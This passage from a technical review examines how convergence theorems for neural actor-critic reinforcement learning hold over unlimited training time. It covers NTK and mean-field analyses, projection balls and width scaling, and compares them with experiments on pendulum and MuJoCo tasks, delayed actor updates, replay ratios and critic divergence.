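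While the weights are near their starting point, the error shrinks at a steady rate, so the total distance the weights move is finite. For example, if the error shrinks by 1 per cent per step, the total movement is at most 100 times the first step, however long training lasts. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the weights stay near their starting point, and the error keeps shrinking at that rate.

Supervised learning has the same kind of result. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) cites proofs that gradient descent fits $n$ examples at a geometric rate once the width is of order $n^4$, which does not depend on training time.

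Agazzi and Lu's theorem requires $\alpha$ to exceed 19,200 when $\gamma=0.9$, the true values have size 1 and the other constants are 1. Their simulation with 100 hidden units and 30 states used $\alpha=500$, and they calculate that the usual initialisation of that network corresponds to $\alpha=10$. They remark that standard results extend the theorem to sampled updates with decreasing step sizes. However, those results require the mean update to behave well everywhere, while the proof controls it only near the initial weights, and a run of noisy updates could move the weights out of that region.

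### What projection costs

Projection keeps the parameters inside the ball, so a bound that relies on it stays valid for all $T$. On its own, projection does not make a critic converge. If the spiral's algorithm kept $\theta$ in an interval, $\theta$ would move to the upper end and stay there, with estimates as far from zero as the interval allows. In a wide network, convergence comes from the near-linearity inside the ball, and the critic is compared only with functions that the ball contains.

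In the toy example, the critic's weights must move a distance of about 14 for its estimate of state 2 to reach the true value of 10. With $R=5$, the estimate stops at 3.5, leaving an error of 6.5 however long training runs. Raising $R$ to 14 removes that error but allows a linearisation error of about 2 at $m=10{,}000$, which more training does not reduce either.

Letting the ball grow with the run, as Naskar and Aggarwal do with $R$ of order $\log T$, removes the first error as $T$ grows, but the width must then grow too. At any fixed width, the guarantee therefore holds only up to a finite training time. Keeping the ball fixed leaves an error floor that more training does not remove. Lee and Orabona call projection an artificial assumption, but their proof without it covers only linear critics. Cayci and colleagues avoid projection for neural critics, but their proof relies on early stopping,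 so it does not cover unlimited training time.

### What a uniform-in-time theorem would have to show

Such a theorem would fix one network and one schedule of step sizes that does not depend on $T$, and would prove something like

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\pi^m_t)\|\le\delta(m),\qquad\delta(m)\to0\ \text{ as }m\to\infty.$$

Requiring the network to stay close to its limit ODE forever would be too strict. Two actors that start almost alike can end at different stationary points, so a tiny error from finite width could separate the network's path from the ODE's without making either result bad.

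The actor's weights pose a problem that TD learning for a fixed policy does not have. In many environments the best policy is deterministic, and a softmax approaches a deterministic policy only as its scores grow without limit. With two actions, lowering the probability of the worse one to 0.001 takes a score difference of 6.9, and lowering it to $10^{-6}$ takes 13.8. To keep approaching such a policy, the weights must eventually leave any fixed ball, so the circular argument of Agazzi and Lu fails for the actor. Entropy regularisation can avoid this problem. Çaycı and colleagues use a pull towards the initial weights that confines the actor for all time without projection, though it changes the objective.

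Fading exploration also loosens the bound as training continues. The critic's correction rate for the rarest state-action pair can be as low as $\eta_t^{n_0}$, so a constant error due to finite width is divided by $\eta_t^{n_0}$ in the bound. In the corridor with the logarithmic schedule, this multiplies the error by about $2.6\times10^{11}$ at $t=10^6$, and the factor keeps growing. Holding exploration at 0.1 would cap the factor at $10^5$, but the critic would then always evaluate the exploring policy, with a bias of order 0.1.

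A batch critic that restarts from its initial weights before each actor update avoids part of the difficulty, because its linearisation has to hold for only one critic run at a time, no matter how many actor updates there are.

Each result below holds for unlimited time, but none covers a finite network whose policy changes.

| Work | Critic | Policy | Updates | What holds as time goes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
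| Tsitsiklis and Van Roy | linear | fixed | sampled, one trajectory | the weights converge with probability 1 |
| Agazzi and Lu | nonlinear, with a large output scale | fixed | mean | the error shrinks exponentially |
| Brandfonbrener and Bruna | homogeneous, any width | fixed | mean | the estimates keep returning to a bounded set |
| Lam and colleagues | infinitely wide | changing | mean (the limit ODE) | the gradient at the last policy goes to zero |

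## Testing the theory against trained agents

Few convergence theorems come with experiments. Chen and colleagues compare their result with four earlier analyses of single-timescale algorithms and note that none of the four included experiments. Their own experiments test the convergence rate and the effect of network width. Evidence on the number of critic updates comes mainly from algorithms that none of the theorems cover.

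### The convergence rate on a pendulum

Chen and colleagues trained their algorithm on a standard simulated task, swinging up a pendulum by applying torque. They averaged the squared policy gradient from step 125 to step $T$ and plotted the average against $T$ on logarithmic axes, where a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ appears as a straight line of slope $-0.5$. The curve was nearly straight after a warm-up of about 250 steps, and the line fitted to the mean of five runs had a slope of $-0.51$.

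This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an upper bound limits only how slowly the error may fall, and any steeper slope would also have agreed with it. The proved bound, including its logarithmic factor, is $\log^2T/\sqrt T$. Its slope is $-0.5+2/\ln T$, or about $-0.28$ at $T=10{,}000$, so the agent's error fell faster than the theorem guarantees. A line that levelled off early would have been more informative, because it would have pointed to a large approximation error or a failed assumption.

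The theorem also ties the step sizes to $T$, so a direct test needs a separate agent for each run length. The paper describes a warm-up and a mean trajectory, which suggests that each run used one step size $\alpha$ and produced a whole curve. On logarithmic axes, the earlier constant-step expression $1/(\alpha T)+\alpha$ has slope $-0.91$ at $T=0.1/\alpha^2$, exactly $-0.5$ at $T=1/\alpha^2$, and $-0.09$ at $T=10/\alpha^2$. A slope near $-0.5$ over a short range could therefore come from a curve that is flattening out. A straight line with that slope over several factors of ten in $T$ would be much harder to explain this way.

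The experiment used a Gaussian actor, which meets the theorem's conditions only if the algorithm truncates it. The fit also covers only one configuration, so it does not test the claim that the error has no width term.

### Width on simulated robots

Chen and colleagues also ran the algorithm on six robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with five random seeds per setting. The table gives the final average reward for a linear critic and for two-hidden-layer critics of different widths.

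| Task | Linear | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 797 | 1,120 | 1,587 | 1,245 | 949 |
| HalfCheetah | 299 | 591 | 1,426 | 2,250 | 1,692 |
| Hopper | 61 | 109 | 534 | 725 | 749 |
| Humanoid | 187 | 264 | 291 | 365 | 449 |
| Swimmer | 36 | 133 | 221 | 251 | 223 |
| Walker2d | 811 | 1,215 | 1,401 | 1,391 | 997 |

On four tasks the reward peaks at width 128 or 256. The drop from the peak to width 512 is about 5.5 standard errors on Ant and 4 on HalfCheetah, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Smaller differences mean little, since the same width-128 critic earns a reward of 221 on Swimmer in the width test but 201 in a separate depth test, where it is the depth-2 entry.

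The bounds concern convergence to a stationary point, not the final reward, so these results do not contradict them. The results do show that a tighter bound for wider networks is a poor guide to choosing a width between 64 and 512. The cause of the decline is unclear. Wider networks may have needed different step sizes, the critic's curvature may have shrunk with width, or the networks may have learned fewer useful features as they became closer to linear. Separating these explanations would take a sweep that retunes the step sizes at each width.

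The linear critic does worst on every task, but it has only six fixed features, each a bell-shaped function centred on one point of the state space. The linearised networks in NTK proofs have far more. HalfCheetah has 17 state coordinates, so a linearised critic with one hidden layer of 128 units has 2,176 features. A fair test of the linear approximation would compare a trained network with its own trained linearisation, which the table does not do.

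### Scaling the output

Georgoudios and colleagues tested different values of the output scaling exponent $s$ on a small forest-management problem from a Python toolbox. In its default version, the forest has three age classes, and each year the owner either waits or cuts. They used a discount factor of 0.7, networks of 10,000 units and 100 runs for each exponent, with each run lasting a million updates (rescaled time $t=100$). The actor approached the best policy fastest when $s$ was near 1, and the runs also differed least there.

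The limit ODE is the same for every $s$ strictly between $1/2$ and 1, so the differences in speed come from finite width. At $s=1/2$ the networks' initial outputs are random and of order 1. The actor's learning rate is $1/(1+t)$, which integrates to only $\ln 101\approx4.6$ by $t=100$. Training moves each score by at most this total multiplied by the kernel, the visit frequencies and the advantages, so the initial outputs can still affect the final scores. Near $s=1$ the initial outputs are only about 0.01, but the weights move far enough to change the kernel.

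The experiment therefore does not show whether learning sped up because the features improved or because the networks started closer to zero. With only six state-action pairs, better features have little to generalise across, so the starting point is the more likely explanation. Running $s=1/2$ with the paired initialisation of Çaycı and colleagues would distinguish the two explanations.

### Delaying the actor

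A batch critic uses new data for every update, but popular algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 store past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them. These algorithms set the number of critic updates per actor update separately from the update-to-data ratio, which is the number of updates per environment step.

TD3 delays the actor so that the critic updates twice as often. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested a similar delay in an algorithm that learns to schedule jobs on machines from a fixed dataset. Without the delay, the gap to the best schedule grew by 11.7 per cent on the smallest problems, 38.5 per cent on medium ones and 112.8 per cent on the largest. Four critic updates per actor update worked best. The paper contrasts this with the original 2018 TD3 results on MuJoCo, where removing the delay lowered performance by 11.4 per cent and delays longer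 than two critic updates also hurt. Extra critic updates evidently help, but the best ratio in these experiments was two to four per actor update, whereas the batch theorems require about 10,000 to reach a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, ran over 33,000 experiments on a task based on data from a water treatment plant. The agent chooses a pump controller's settings and is rewarded for keeping the water flow close to its target. Shah and colleagues compared a fixed number of critic updates with an adaptive rule that trains the critic until its error on a batch falls below a threshold. The adaptive rule was more reliable. Critics with 256 units per layer also varied less between runs than critics with 64.

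This is the closest experimental support for the batch analysis, whose central idea is to make the critic accurate before updating the actor. However, the task has no states, so the critic predicts an immediate reward by ordinary regression. Because it never learns from its own estimates, the instabilities specific to TD learning cannot arise.

In the same study, multiplying a Gaussian actor's learning rate by 10 or more made performance collapse when the critic's learning rate was also high. Making 10 times as many actor updates at the original rate was relatively stable. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to large simultaneous changes in the actor and critic networks, which fits the small-gain condition's limit on how fast the actor may move relative to the critic. With an actor based on the beta distribution, which has bounded support, raising the learning rate and making more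 updates had almost the same effect.

### Reusing data many times

According to *R2R2* (2026), standard algorithms keep the update-to-data ratio at 1 to avoid overfitting, while recent ones use about 20. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, reports that higher ratios let agents learn more from each interaction but bring estimation bias, overfitting and loss of plasticity, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn. One SAC variant it covers reached a ratio of 32 by normalising the critic's features. For the same amount of data, computation rises in proportion to the ratio. Higher ratios are useful when data are hard to collect, as with a physical robot, and much less so when a simulator can generate data easily.

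Higher ratios do not always help. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) found that learning slowed as the ratio rose, and suggests that TD3's critic may have fitted the values too poorly. *FIRE* (2026) notes that SAC with SimBa, a recent network design, has not scaled beyond a ratio of 1 without periodically resetting the weights. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) suggests that higher ratios can fail because the gradients carry little useful signal after many updates on uniformly sampled old data. *SingularClip* (2026) limits the singular values of the weight matrices. At eight updates per step, a tight limit worked best, which the paper interprets as a sign of greater plasticity loss.

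Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of failures in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, which covers 612 runs of SAC and TD3 on five MuJoCo tasks. Most of their critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units. They stopped a run when the critic's loss passed $10^8$ or the magnitude of its average value estimate passed $10^6$. The table shows how often they stopped SAC runs on Walker2d for these reasons.

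| Critic | Updates per step | Run length in steps | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| width 2,048 | 4 | 80,000 | 31 of 64 |
| width 2,048 | 16 | 30,000 | 10 of 10 |
| width 2,048 with layer normalisation | 4 | 80,000 | 0 of 32 |
| width 256 | 16 | 40,000 | 0 of 24 |

Value estimates in the stopped runs had reached about $10^5$. In a separate comparison on the same task, agents that avoided divergence typically earned about 250 per episode. Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, prevented the divergence, but agents using it earned only about 85.

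Bu and colleagues found that dormant units, which stay almost inactive on every test input, did not predict divergence. On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, but no run diverged, and at 16 updates per step the reward kept rising for 60,000 steps. Early growth in the value estimates was a better predictor. Stopping the Walker2d runs whose estimates had grown fastest by step 15,000 saved 9.9 per cent of the computation, even after accounting for runs stopped by mistake.

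Bu and colleagues changed the batch size from 2,048 to 256 along with the width, so width may not be the only cause of the contrast between widths 2,048 and 256. Ordinary networks also lack the theory's $1/\sqrt m$ output scaling, so at a fixed learning rate each update changes the output more as the width grows. The contrast therefore may not contradict the theory, in which wider networks behave better.

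### Why the batch analysis has no such failures

The batch theorems do not cover the conditions that cause these failures, because they assume a new transition for every critic update. An algorithm with a replay buffer uses each transition, on average, as many times as the ratio multiplied by the batch size, which is about 8,000 times at ratio 4 and batch size 2,048. Reuse removes the error due to too few updates, but not the error due to too little data. In the earlier example with one state, one action, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of standard deviation 1, a critic trained to convergence on 100 stored rewards still has a standard error of 1, because the average reward has a standard error of 0.1 and discounting multiplies it by 10.

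The theorems also assume that the data come from the current policy, but a replay buffer holds data from many older policies. The one-weight critic described earlier diverges if more than 73 per cent of the replayed transitions go from state 1 to state 2. In that case, extra updates per environment step make the weight grow further before new data can correct it.

Projection prevents unbounded growth in most of the theorems. The critic restarts in the algorithm of Wang, Cai and colleagues require many samples, but they also prevent any loss of plasticity from carrying over. Practitioners use a similar remedy, periodically resetting the critic. When Bu and colleagues did this on HalfCheetah at ratio 16, the agent with resets finished ahead on all six paired seeds.

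The experiments therefore support the idea that an accurate critic makes the actor's updates more reliable. They do not support expecting the same benefit from thousands of updates on stored data. None of them uses the algorithm in the theorems, which keeps the actor frozen and draws new data for every critic update.

### Whether the kernel stays fixed

Bu and colleagues did not measure the tangent kernel, but their results suggest that it changed a great deal. When the output weights are also trained, the kernel includes the inner products of the last hidden layer's activations, so it changes when those activations change. On HalfCheetah, these activations lost much of their effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions they span. In a lazy ReLU network of width 2,048 whose weights move a total distance of 1, only about 2 per cent of the units switch on or off at a given input.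 That is hard to reconcile with three quarters of the units becoming dormant in the experiments.

The size of the value estimates also suggests that the critics may not stay close to their linearisation. On HalfCheetah, the estimates were of order 100. In the one-hidden-layer ReLU network used earlier, the weights must move a distance of at least 141 to raise the output from 0 to 100 at an input of length 1. With $R = 141$ and width 2,048, the estimate $0.8R^2/\sqrt m$ allows a linearisation error of about 350, which is larger than the value itself. This is only a rough guide, because the real critics have two hidden layers and a different scaling.

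Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics*, raised the theoretical objection for actor-critic algorithms. They object that an NTK analysis leaves out the learning of features from data, which is a main reason for using neural networks. Their alternative is a mean-field analysis, which describes an infinitely wide network by the distribution of its units' weights. The critic is

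$$Q(x)=\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma(x;\theta_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is an output scale, not a step size. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt m$ gives the NTK scaling, and keeping $\alpha$ fixed as $m$ grows corresponds to $s=1$. The distribution of weights then moves a distance of order $1/\alpha$, which does not vanish as the network widens.

Zhang and colleagues let the critic learn $\eta$ times as fast as the actor, in continuous time. Up to constants, they bound the average gap between the best policy and the learned one by

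$$\frac1T+\sqrt{\frac1\alpha+\frac{\sqrt\alpha}{\eta}+\frac1{\eta T}}.$$

With $\eta=\alpha^{3/2}$, the bound approaches order $1/\sqrt\alpha$ as $T$ grows. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 requires $\alpha=100$, which lets the distribution of weights move about 0.01. A gap of 0.01 requires $\alpha=10{,}000$ and limits the movement to about 0.0001. The features may move more than in the NTK limit, but a sharper guarantee requires them to move less. Zhang and colleagues place their update in the lazy regime. Their algorithm keeps the weights close to their starting distribution by drawing new critic weights whenever the distance reaches a threshold, while leaving the policy unchanged.

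Li and colleagues study finite-width critics that take only one gradient step each time before their weights are copied to the target network, which supplies the values in the TD target. Their environments have a fixed number of stages and a hidden quadratic signal in the observations. They prove that a single update of all the weights responds $2(d+1)$ times as strongly to this signal as an update of the output weights alone, where $d$ is the dimension of the observations (a factor of 22 for $d=10$). Useful learning can also start before the later values are accurate, because a poor estimate at one stage can still carry information about the signal to the stage before it.

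The paper presents this as feature learning, but the weights move very little. With the usual $1/\sqrt m$ output scaling, $d=10$ and 10,000 units, the first update moves each hidden weight vector by at most 0.016, compared with an initial length of 1. To leading order in width, the linearised network with all its weights trained would show the same 22-fold advantage, because its features include the gradients with respect to the hidden weights. The comparison therefore shows that training the hidden weights helps, but it doesn't show that the kernel has to change.

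The algorithm also has no actor during learning. It collects data with uniformly random actions and, after training, switches to the actions with the highest critic values. Because the critic never influences the policy that generates the data, the analysis avoids the coupling that makes actor-critic proofs difficult. For $d=10$, with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, the sufficient condition for the regret bound is about $10^{14}$ episodes per stage.
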